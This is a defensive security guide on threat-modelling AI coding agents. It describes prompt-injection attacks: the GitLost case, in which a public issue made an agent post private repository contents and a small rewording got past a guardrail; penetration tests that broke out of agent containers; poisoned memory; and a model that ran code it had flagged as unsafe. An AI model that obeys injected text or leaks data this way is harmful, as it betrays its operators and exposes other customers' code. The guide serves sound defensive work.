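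Lists of approved senders also don't screen the content that an approved person asks the assistant to read. Eykholt and colleagues point out that hostile instructions could arrive in a file, a photo or a search result. Because the main session can change OpenClaw's own settings and code, such instructions could in theory switch off its security features. The team regards this risk as a consequence of letting an agent act as its user, so patching one bug would not remove it.

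In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar notes that users have to turn on OpenClaw's sandbox and that the documentation calls it "not a perfect security boundary". Eykholt and colleagues write that permissions can be set globally or for an agent, a session or a tool, with complex rules about which setting takes precedence. A user could therefore write a policy that passes an audit but permits something they never intended.

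### Changes that break the assumption unnoticed

A system can meet the single-tenant assumption on its first day and stop meeting it later, even if nobody changes the orchestrator's code.

| Change | What is no longer true | How the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A private repository becomes public | Only employees write issues and read the agent's comments | An alert when a repository's visibility changes |
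| A token covers more repositories | A run can reach only the repository it works on | A regular comparison with an approved list |
| Another team or company uses the same runner or cache | Only this operator's runs leave files there | A harmless marker file that turns up in someone else's run |
| The agent keeps notes across issues | An issue affects only the run that handles it | A log of every change to the notes |
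| New members join a chat channel that directs the agent | Everyone who gives instructions may use all the agent's permissions | A comparison of members with approved users |
| The dashboard accepts outside connections | Only programs on the same machine can open it | A connection test from another machine |

These changes often look like routine administration. Someone publishes a repository because customers asked to see the code, or invites a contractor to a channel to discuss a release. The person making the change may not know that an agent's permissions depended on the repository being private or the channel being internal.

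Old settings can also stay in force after a repository becomes public. GitHub Agentic Workflows filters authors by default in public repositories, but a team that wrote "none" into its workflow while the repository was private would have to remember to change that setting before making the repository public.

A wider token can be even harder to spot. GitHub's system uses a secret with a particular name to read repositories, even if the workflow file does not mention that secret. If an administrator replaces the secret with a token for the whole organisation, workflows that rely on it can read more without any change to their files. A workflow can avoid this with GitHub's documented setting `allowed-repos: current`, which limits the agent's GitHub tools to the workflow's own repository.

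An injection can persist in notes that an agent keeps between runs. McKerchar ranks injections by how far they spread. The least serious kind lasts one session, the next enters the agent's memory, and the two most serious reach other agents through messages or shared storage. He calls a poisoned memory entry "a backdoor that loads every session" and advises operators to log writes to memory as security events. Limiting the system to a single tenant doesn't prevent any of this, because all the affected runs belong to the same operator.

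### GitLost

Two of these conditions, a broad token and a public repository, were present in a case that Levi reported in *GitLost* on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, a public issue led an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows to disclose the contents of a private repository. Levi leads research at Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents.

The workflow started when someone assigned an issue. Its agent read the title and description, could read public and private repositories in the same organisation, and replied with a comment. mcp.directory's *GitLost*, an analysis on a site about MCP servers, reproduces the workflow's settings. They declared only read permissions and allowed one kind of write, a comment on the issue. The attack went as follows:

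1. **From issue to prompt.** The researchers filed an issue in a public repository that looked like a routine follow-up from a sales executive. One of its questions concerned a file in a private repository. After someone or something assigned the issue, the agent took the questions as its task.
2. **From public to private repository.** The agent fetched the README from each repository. The token allowed both requests.
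3. **From agent to public comment.** The agent proposed a reply that contained both files. GitHub's staged-write system posted it, and anyone could read it.

mcp.directory identifies the gap between the last two steps. One rule controlled which repositories the agent could read, and another controlled what kinds of change it could propose. Neither checked whether the text of a permitted comment had come from a private repository.

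Levi reports that adding one ordinary linking word to the request bypassed the GitHub guardrails meant to prevent this. Accounts differ on which guardrail failed. mcp.directory attributes the failure to the separate job that scans proposed writes. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the model refused the instruction, then accepted it once it seemed to continue an existing task. Levi writes that the model reframed its output instead of refusing, which fits the second account better. However, Expert Insights identifies the model as Copilot, while the workflow's settings name Claude Opus 4.6.

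The test used Noma's own repositories, and the private file contained little more than a title and a short description. The same route would have worked for a longer file, but the test doesn't show how easily a stranger could use it elsewhere. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* says that only users with write access can start a workflow by default. Levi says an automation assigned the issue, whereas mcp.directory says the researchers assigned it themselves. An outsider would need an organisation that assigns new issues automatically, or an employee who assigns the issue without noticing the odd question in it.

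The author filter raises a similar doubt. mcp.directory lists it among the defences in operation, but it would have treated an issue from the repository's owner as approved. If the researchers filed the issue from the owner's account, the test provides little evidence of how the filter handles issues from strangers.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison credits Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner with an earlier attack through GitHub's MCP server. The agent in Noma's test used the same server, but inside GitHub's own product and behind several more defences.

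### Whose fault was GitLost?

Several developers objected that Noma had caused the problem itself. The workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository, so the agent could not have reached the private one without the broader token the researchers supplied. GitHub's documentation supports this objection. An agent needs extra authentication to read other private repositories, and GitHub was already advising operators in May to limit tokens to the repositories they need.

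mcp.directory replies that a researcher always has to set up the conditions for a demonstration, and that the useful question is how many organisations have a similar token. It suspects that more do than have checked, but offers no count. There is certainly demand for agents with a wide reach. When GitHub announced the public preview, GitHub quoted an engineer at Carvana, an American car retailer, who praised the system for making changes across several repositories.

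The critics are right that the token was too broad, but GitHub's defaults made this hard to see. Anyone reviewing the workflow file would have found read-only permissions and no mention of another repository, which a token stored under the special name would explain. Levi told SC Media, in *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, that the danger lies in a mismatch between where an agent gets its permissions and where it gets its input. In a case like this, the permissions come from the whole organisation and the input from the public.

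The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub knew Noma planned to publish but did not answer questions from the news site The Register. Noma had proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it. A few days after the disclosure, mcp.directory found no CVE, code fix or official statement.

GitHub changed the relevant part of the system soon afterwards. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a pull request from 12 July, lets operators opt out of default limits on moving data from private repositories to public places. According to the pull request, the gateway's specification already defined these controls. Operators can exempt particular tool servers from one of the limits or, except in strict mode, turn off all the limits. The pull request doesn't mention GitLost, so only the dates suggest a connection.

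The Next Web says that GitLost has no code fix, which is true of the injection but not of the disclosure. GitHub can restrict, at the gateway, which repositories an agent reads. If the gateway blocked a run in a public repository from reading private ones, the same issue could still hijack the agent, but the agent would have no private file to post.

The example company's agents have the access that made GitLost possible, and their orchestrator has no such gateway. Separate tokens would remove the problem. Until the company has them, it could log every file request and raise an alert when a run that began in one repository reads another, as mcp.directory recommends. An alert might come too late to stop the comment, but the company would know what had leaked.

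Private material has also reached public repositories in practice, not just in researchers' tests. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the images came from more than 300 organisations and included billing records.

### The example company in four forms

The company runs its agents across a whole organisation. It could have started with one repository, and it might later sell the same system to others.

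| Form | Who can write issues | What an agent can reach | Threats that appear at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One private repository | Employees | That repository and the secrets on its runner | Hostile packages, customer text that an employee pastes into an issue, a compromised tracker, and agents' own mistakes |
| One public repository | Anyone with an account | Code that is already public, and the secrets on the runner | Injection by strangers, public leaks of secrets, floods of issues, and hostile changes to software that outsiders download |
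| Whole organisation | Anyone with an account | All three repositories | Private code in public comments, damage that spreads between repositories, and staff who use an agent to read code they cannot open themselves |
| Hosted service | Customers' staff, and strangers on customers' public trackers | Potentially everything the service stores | Customers who attack each other or the service, files left over from other customers' runs, and one flaw that exposes everyone |

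The first form comes closest to a single level of trust. Even there, an employee may copy a customer's email into an issue without reading all of it, and the tracker will record the employee as the author. An author filter cannot detect that the text came from outside, so the agents still need limits on what they can install and where they can send data.

In the second form, source code leaks no longer matter because the code is already public. Secrets on the runner still matter, and so does sabotage, since other people now download and run what the agents help write. The company could tolerate a hijacked agent that reads the whole repository, but not one that can publish a release.

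Extending the system to a whole organisation adds no tenant and need not let anyone new write issues. But a single token with broader access is enough to create the conditions for GitLost. If the company uses separate tokens and runs for public issues and private code, this third form becomes several copies of the first two.

Some bugs need changes in both public and private code. An employee could start those runs after reading the issue and describing the fault in their own words. The agent would publish nothing, and an employee would check the public part of the fix and copy it to the public repository. This takes more work than using a shared token, but probably only a few issues need it. If runs have to cover several repositories, GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends GitHub Apps over personal tokens, because Apps allow finer limits on access and renew their credentials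 automatically.

The single-tenant assumption is false in the hosted form, so the company has to add the isolation between customers, per-user authorisation and dashboard login that it had left out. Each customer is now both someone to protect and a possible attacker. If the isolation fails, a stranger who files an issue on one customer's public tracker may reach another customer's private code, even if that second customer's own tracker is private.

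### Penetration tests of two hosted systems

Eykholt and colleagues, the IBM Research team that analysed OpenClaw, found this kind of exposure in a real product. They penetration-tested two proprietary agent products in 2025 and published the results in 2026 without naming the products.

| | Assistant for GitHub issues | Platform for building agents |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Diagnoses a bug and proposes a fix when a developer tags an issue | Lets users create chatbots with tools and publish them |
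| Attacker's access | Permission to open an issue, plus an owner who tags it, or write access to a registered repository | An ordinary user's access to the design tools |
| What the team achieved | Ran its own commands on the hosting platform and gained access to storage with copies of other subscribed repositories | Ran its own commands on the hosting platform and found certificates, internal addresses and data from earlier runs |
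| Fixes | The team told the developers and made recommendations, but the paper describes no fixes | The same |

The team crossed several boundaries in the assistant to get from one customer's issue to other customers' code. A repository owner tagged the issue, perhaps without seeing instructions that GitHub did not display. The assistant's command tool allowed only listed programs and banned some of their options, but two of those programs could start others in ways the developers had missed. From inside the container, the team could connect to an outside server and reach the cloud storage that held the copies of customers' code.

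Closing any one of those gaps would have helped, but the last is the one whose consequences differ between a hosted service and a private one. A container with access to every stored repository exposes one company's code to an attacker in a single-tenant system, whereas here it exposed the code of every customer with a copy in that storage.

An attacker could also influence the assistant's fixes without breaking out of anything. The assistant checked the error reports in an issue against the actual code, but when the two disagreed, it often relied on the issue. The team could get it to change its own copy of the code to match a false report, and the changed copy then shaped the proposed fix. Because anyone could use the assistant and it gave detailed feedback even after a failed attack, an attacker could practise on a private project first.

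The assistant's developers told the team that a user who tags an issue consents to "any and all actions performed by the agent". That is a weak defence even when the agent serves only one company, since the user may not have seen the whole issue. It makes no sense for a hosted service, because one customer has no right to consent to disclosing another customer's code. The developers had also relied on existing cloud monitoring, which didn't flag the attack because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

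On the second product, a model recognised that the code the team requested might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The platform also let users supply code for their own tools and run it through a test page without involving a model, so more resistant models would not have prevented this. Users of such a platform need to run code, so its security depended on the container, which had unrestricted internet access. The container also kept data after a run ended, so one user could come across files from another user's work.

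The team examined only two products. It had the source code and a separate test copy of the assistant, but considers this access a convenience, since a determined attacker could have learned much the same by using the product. The assistant ran open-source models, and current ones may be harder to hijack, but the weaknesses in storage and networking did not depend on the model.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend that access to tools and data depend on the details of each task, including who owns the repository. For the example company's hosted service, this would mean giving each run a storage credential that opens only one customer's files, and destroying the run's container and disk afterwards. Before accepting a second customer, the company could create two test accounts, place a marker file in one, and try to read it from a run that belongs to the other. It should repeat the test whenever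 it changes its storage or runners.

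## What does a complete threat model look like for one deployment?

The example company has a single tenant, so its threat model can focus on what text written by strangers can do. It can follow the layout of the full threat model published for Apache Magpie, a set of instructions and tools for agents that open-source maintainers run on their own computers. Magpie's maintainers reviewed that threat model in November 2026. The company can copy few of Magpie's controls, because Magpie's operator confirms every change before the agent makes it, while the company's agents work unattended.

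### Assumptions, assets and actors

Magpie labels each claim with its origin: a maintainer's document, a maintainer's answer, a cautious default, or a guess from reading the code. Nobody is allowed to dismiss a security report based on a default or a guess. The example company can similarly write down where each assumption came from.

| Assumption | How the company knows |
|---|---|
| Only employees can merge into the main branch | An engineer tried to merge with the agents' token, and GitHub refused |
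| Every employee may read all three repositories | The managing director confirmed it |
| The server runs no other company's programs | An engineer checked the server |
| GitHub applies each token's permissions correctly | The company takes this on trust |
| An attacker controls all the model's output once it has read a stranger's text | This is a deliberate worst case and needs no evidence |

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to set priorities by impact and to use likelihood only when choosing a response. Multiplying a severe impact by a low probability can make the risk look negligible. The company therefore ranks its assets by who would suffer and whether anyone could undo the harm:

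1. The released software, because customers run it on their own machines.
2. The source code in the two private repositories, which nobody can make secret again after a leak.
3. The repository token, the tracker key, the model API key and the build system's secrets, which the company can revoke.
4. The accuracy of the tracker, especially reports of unfixed vulnerabilities.
5. Staff time, server capacity and the model budget.

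The actors are strangers with a tracker account, package authors, anyone who gains control of the tracker, and employees who make mistakes. Magpie adds the "steered agent". This agent can output any command and write any file its sandbox allows, but it can act outside the sandbox only through the enforcement code or with the operator's approval. Magpie's enforcement code does not distinguish between "an injected instruction and an honest mistake". The company can likewise keep one list of what an agent could do, regardless of who or what misled it.

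### Ten threats

According to Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a well-written threat gives the attacker, the conditions the attack needs, what the attacker does, and the consequences. In the first threat to this deployment, the attacker is a stranger with a tracker account. As long as the agents' token covers all three repositories, the stranger can file an issue that gets an agent to copy private code into a public comment, where anyone can read it.

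The table summarizes each threat and adds a control and a test. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) also pairs each threat with a control in ordinary code, to limit the damage from prompt injection without claiming to solve it. The company needs all the controls below, but so far it has only the check on identifiers and the rule about merging.

| | Entry point | Boundary it must cross | Worst outcome if the model obeys | Enforced control | The control has failed if |
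|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue description | Agent to repository | Private code appears in a public comment or pull request | A token that covers only the issue's own repository | A run on a public test issue can read a marker in a private repository, or the marker appears in any output |
| 2 | Issue comment | Workspace to host | The agent steals the orchestrator's credentials | A container for the agent, with the credentials outside it | A search of everything the agent can read finds a marker from the orchestrator's settings |
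| 3 | Package that the agent installs | Agent to network | The package's author receives everything in the workspace | A private package store as the only permitted source | A harmless test package contacts an address that the company owns but has not allowed |
| 4 | Issue description | Pull request to build system | A build publishes a hostile release | Builds of agents' branches wait for an employee | A test branch starts a build before anyone approves it |
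| 5 | Issue description | Agent to tracker | The agent closes another customer's security report | Staged writes that can change only the current issue | A request to close a second test issue succeeds |
| 6 | Issue that asks for follow-up work | Agent to tracker | The agent files hundreds of issues, and each starts another agent | Caps on writes, runs and spending | A test project with each cap set to two allows a third write or run |
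| 7 | Error message from another program | Agent to repository | The agent rewrites the instructions or settings for later runs | A check that rejects changes to protected files | A blank line added to AGENTS.md or WORKFLOW.md gets into a pull request |
| 8 | Files left by an earlier run | One workspace to the next | A hijacked agent takes over the next one | A new workspace for every run | A marker file from one run is present in the next |
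| 9 | Identifier from a compromised tracker | Tracker to orchestrator | The orchestrator deletes files elsewhere on the server, whatever the model does | A check on the identifier and the finished path | On a test machine, a malformed identifier changes anything outside the workspace directory |
| 10 | Plausible bug report | Pull request to main branch | Customers receive a new vulnerability | An employee's approval before any merge | The agents' account can merge a test change without approval |

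The error message in threat 7 can come from outside the company's own code. *CARI* (2026) describes attacks through a compromised live component, such as a backend or deployment service, whose output reaches a coding agent during normal debugging. The attacker doesn't have to change the victim's repository, prompt or tools.

Each category of flaw in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) has an untrusted input, a privileged operation that the input reaches, and a component that should have prevented this. The company can check each row of its threat model for the same three parts. For threat 10, software can require an approval, but only a person's judgement can stop a bad change from reaching customers. The test therefore covers only whether approval is required, and the company has to measure the judgement separately by planting harmless flaws for reviewers to find.

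### Running the tests safely

For most of these tests, an engineer should replace the model with a script that makes the requests a hijacked agent would make. A real model might refuse, and the test would then pass without reaching the control. The engineer should also run each test before adding its control, because a test that passes on an unprotected system is broken.

A marker is a random string that grants no access, so leaking it during a test does no harm. The engineer puts markers in copies of the repositories and in test settings, then searches for them in comments, pull requests, commits, build logs and the record of outgoing requests. An exact search, like a secret scanner, would miss an encoded marker, so the test for threats 1 and 2 fails whenever the agent can read the marker, even if it never publishes it.

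Controls can also crash. Magpie's threat model records what each component does on an error. If the checker that decides which models may see private mail fails, it blocks the request, but if the program that inspects shell commands fails, it lets them through. The example company should stop each of its controls in turn and confirm that the agents stop too.

Magpie also lists "false friends", features that people may mistake for protection. One is a list of forbidden shell commands, which Magpie treats as advisory because the network allowlist is the real control. The example company's list would include its workspace directories and a passing test suite, since the agent may have edited the tests.

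Before publishing, the Magpie project tested a draft against about 40 past issues, pull requests and scanner alerts. It then narrowed three claims that would have led someone to dismiss problems the project had fixed. The example company has no history to use, but it can test its table against other people's incidents. GitLost is a case of threat 1, and Novee's attack on OpenAI's duplicate-issue workflow is a case of threat 8. RoguePilot crossed the boundaries in threats 2 and 3. The attack in which Jha added a comment after a maintainer's approval matches no threat in the table, because the company's agents start without approval. The company should consider that attack when it adds an approval step.

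### The deployment after one redesign

The company now makes three changes:

1. **One repository per token.** The orchestrator chooses the token according to the repository the issue belongs to, never according to the issue's text.
2. **Staged writes.** The agent must not be able to read the token that carries out its writes, so each run gets its own container and a read-only token, and the company deletes the container afterwards. The model's API key moves behind a proxy.
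3. **Held builds.** An employee approves each automated build of an agent's branch. The approval covers one exact commit, so later changes need a new one. To test this, an engineer approves a test branch, adds a commit and checks that no build starts.

| Threat | Result | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Private code in public | Disappears | Runs on public issues cannot open private code |
| 2. Stolen credentials | Shrinks | A read-only token for one repository, and use of the model up to the spending cap |
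| 3. Hostile package | Shrinks | Runs on the public repository hold only public code, but a run on a private repository can still leak it |
| 4. Hostile build | Shrinks | An employee may approve a branch without understanding it |
| 5. Changes to other issues | Shrinks | Other reports are safe, but the agent can still post false advice on its own issue |
| 6. Floods | Shrinks | One run can no longer file hundreds of issues, but many issues can still start many runs |
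| 7. Edited instructions | Disappears | The list of protected files has to keep up with what the harness loads |
| 8. Leftover files | Disappears | Nothing, as long as the company deletes each container |
| 9. Forged identifier | Remains | The orchestrator runs outside the containers, so its own check still has to work |
| 10. Plausible vulnerability | Remains | The reviewer's judgement |

Threats 3 and 6 shrink but do not disappear because the three changes do not include the package store or the cap on runs. An outcome that does disappear stays away only while the matching test passes.

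Holding builds for approval works only if employees have time to review them. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examined pull requests in which agents changed a program and its deployment set-up together. Between 43.1% and 56.2% of them merged without human inspection, while those that people explicitly reviewed waited about 16 to 50 hours. These figures are for merges, not build approvals, but a similar wait would tempt employees to approve builds without reviewing them. The company can reduce approvals by letting agents run tests inside their containers, which hold no build secrets, and asking for approval only when a change is ready for a full build.

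For threat 10, the company can at least direct the reviewer's attention. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that reviewers who concentrate on the requested change miss edits elsewhere. It recommends automatically flagging deleted tests and any drop in the number of assertions, the lines in a test that check the result. Using a second model to help with the review is less dependable. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites a study in which misleading descriptions led model-assisted reviewers to approve malicious reversions.

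### Exclusions and remaining risks

| Excluded threat | Reason |
|---|---|
| An employee who misuses access the company meant to give | The employee could do the same harm without an agent, now that each token covers one repository |
| One customer attacking another | The company runs no agents for customers |
| Outages at GitHub, the tracker or a package registry | Their operators deal with these, and the agents can wait |
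| Secrets encoded in the timing of requests | Runs on strangers' issues hold little worth stealing this way |

Magpie's threat model excludes automatic merging because Magpie doesn't offer it, but notes that a maintainer who approves without reading would in effect bring it back. The same is true at the example company, so its exclusions also depend on how employees behave.

The draft *Threat Modeling Guide* from W3C, the web standards body, includes responsibilities left to others, chosen responses and residual risk in the analysis. Magpie lists an event that would reopen the decision for each accepted risk, and the example company also names an owner for each one.

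| Remaining risk | Owner | Reconsider when |
|---|---|---|
| A plausible vulnerability passes review | Head of engineering | Reviewers miss a planted flaw |
| A package leaks a private repository | Engineer in charge of builds | An agent installs a version that nobody has approved |
| The model's provider receives private code | Managing director | The provider or its terms change |
| An agent posts false advice | Support manager | A customer reports a wrong reply |
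| Strangers use up the daily allowance for public issues | Support manager | Work stops at the cap twice in a month |

The owner of the package risk should first decide whether to build the private package store.

### STRIDE on the same example

Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s. To apply it, an analyst diagrams the system's parts and the data flows between them, then checks each for six kinds of threat.

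| STRIDE category | Question for the example company | Threats in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (false claims of identity) | Who could forge a tracker record? | 9 |
| Tampering (unauthorised changes to data) | Who can alter the files a later run will load? | 7, 8 |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Could the company prove who closed a report? | None |
| Information disclosure | What private data can get out? | 1, 2, 3 |
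| Denial of service | Can a stranger use up the agents' capacity? | 6 |
| Elevation of privilege | Can a stranger's text use permissions the stranger lacks? | 4, 5 |

The deployment has a repudiation gap, because its runs share one token and GitHub's records cannot show which run made a change. Magpie has a row for a similar dispute, over whether an agent or a person closed a report, and addresses it by giving the agent its own account. The example company should also give its agent its own account, and have the staging component record which run each write came from.

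STRIDE helps less with the cause of these threats. *TRACE* (2026) objects that STRIDE's categories don't cover who the actor is or whether the action was authorised. In threat 1, the agent's identity is genuine, its token is valid, and GitHub permits both the reading and the comment. An analyst can classify the result as information disclosure, but only after realising that text written by a stranger can determine which requests the agent makes.

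Magpie's STRIDE table splits this cause across three categories. Hostile text in a report counts as tampering if it changes how the agent classifies the report, as information disclosure if it asks for private correspondence, and as elevation of privilege if it tells the agent to take on another role. An analyst who works through one category at a time could miss that all three start at the prompt.

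*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, attributes the difficulty to the diagram. STRIDE assigns each element a single type, but an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The company can work around this by drawing the prompt as a separate element and connecting every source of text to it. Microsoft's guidance on AI systems likewise calls prompt assembly "a first-class security boundary".

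Threat 10 fits no STRIDE category well because an authorised employee merges the change. Microsoft warns that STRIDE may miss design flaws that an analyst would find only by thinking like an attacker.

### OWASP's guidance and MAESTRO

OWASP starts with what the agent reads. Its trust-boundary diagram connects the developer, the agent, outside content, the model's provider, tool servers and the build system. OWASP lists issues, comments, changelogs, error messages and tool responses as text that the agent can take as instructions. An analyst who followed this approach would quickly find threats 1 to 4 and 7.

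The guidance also covers a threat missing from the company's table. Models sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and attackers register those names. The agent then installs a hostile package without any prompt injection. A private package store would prevent this too. Until the company has one, it can follow OWASP's advice to block packages below a minimum age.

OWASP's diagram has a developer who approves the agent's work or lets it proceed automatically, but no orchestrator. The diagram would not lead an analyst to threat 9, in which the damage happens before any prompt exists. The recommendations also list enforced boundaries, such as network limits, alongside tools that only flag suspicious text, so the analyst has to separate the two.

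Ken Huang devised a third method, MAESTRO, for systems built from AI agents. It divides a system into seven layers and looks at threats across them. Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* explains why the connections between layers matter. A conventional scanner flags code that runs a command, but the real threat is that a model chooses the command's arguments after reading untrusted text. At the example company, an analyst using MAESTRO would trace an issue all the way to the build.

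*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) applies MAESTRO to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. It identifies 48 threats and scores them separately for five ways of deploying the protocol. Eight threats rated high in at least one deployment. Because severity can depend on the deployment, the company should not copy a rating from someone else's system, even one that runs the same software. A small firm would also struggle to keep a list of 48 threats current, and a list organized by layer can still omit a threat like the password-reset link, where every component works as intended. Bishop Fox expects analysts to end up using both STRIDE and MAESTRO.

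There is little evidence on how well such methods work in practice. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three other methods, all adapted to AI, to a small firm's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The methods found different threats and gave limited help with risks from the software supply chain and human behaviour. The study covered only one system, which was not a coding agent. Still, the example company's largest remaining risks concern packages and reviewers, so it should check those by hand whichever method it uses.

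### Events that require a revision

| Event | What may no longer be true | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Every write goes through the staging component | Add a row for what the tool can reach, and look for markers in its output |
| A wider token | A run can read only one repository | Repeat test 1 with a marker in every repository |
| A change of repository visibility | Only employees can write the issues and read the comments | Review the actors and assets, and search old issues and logs for private material before publishing |
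| A new trigger, such as a comment that starts a run | The company knows whose text can start an agent | Review the actors, and repeat tests 4 and 6 |
| A new model | Reviewers catch most of its mistakes | Repeat all the tests, and plant new flaws for reviewers |

The scripted tests should give the same results after the model is changed, because they don't use the model. If a result changes, something else changed too, perhaps the harness, whose new version may load different instruction files.

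Magpie also revises its threat model when a security report fits none of its categories. Whenever someone edits the threat model, the project checks the new version against problems it has already fixed, and rejects the edit if applying the new version would have led reviewers to dismiss one of them. A new skill that lets an agent draft code changes does not pass review until the threat model has a row for it.

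The example company can adopt the same rule for pull requests that change its agents' tools, triggers or settings. But an administrator can expand a token's permissions or make a repository public without opening a pull request, so the company should also run the scripted tests every night.
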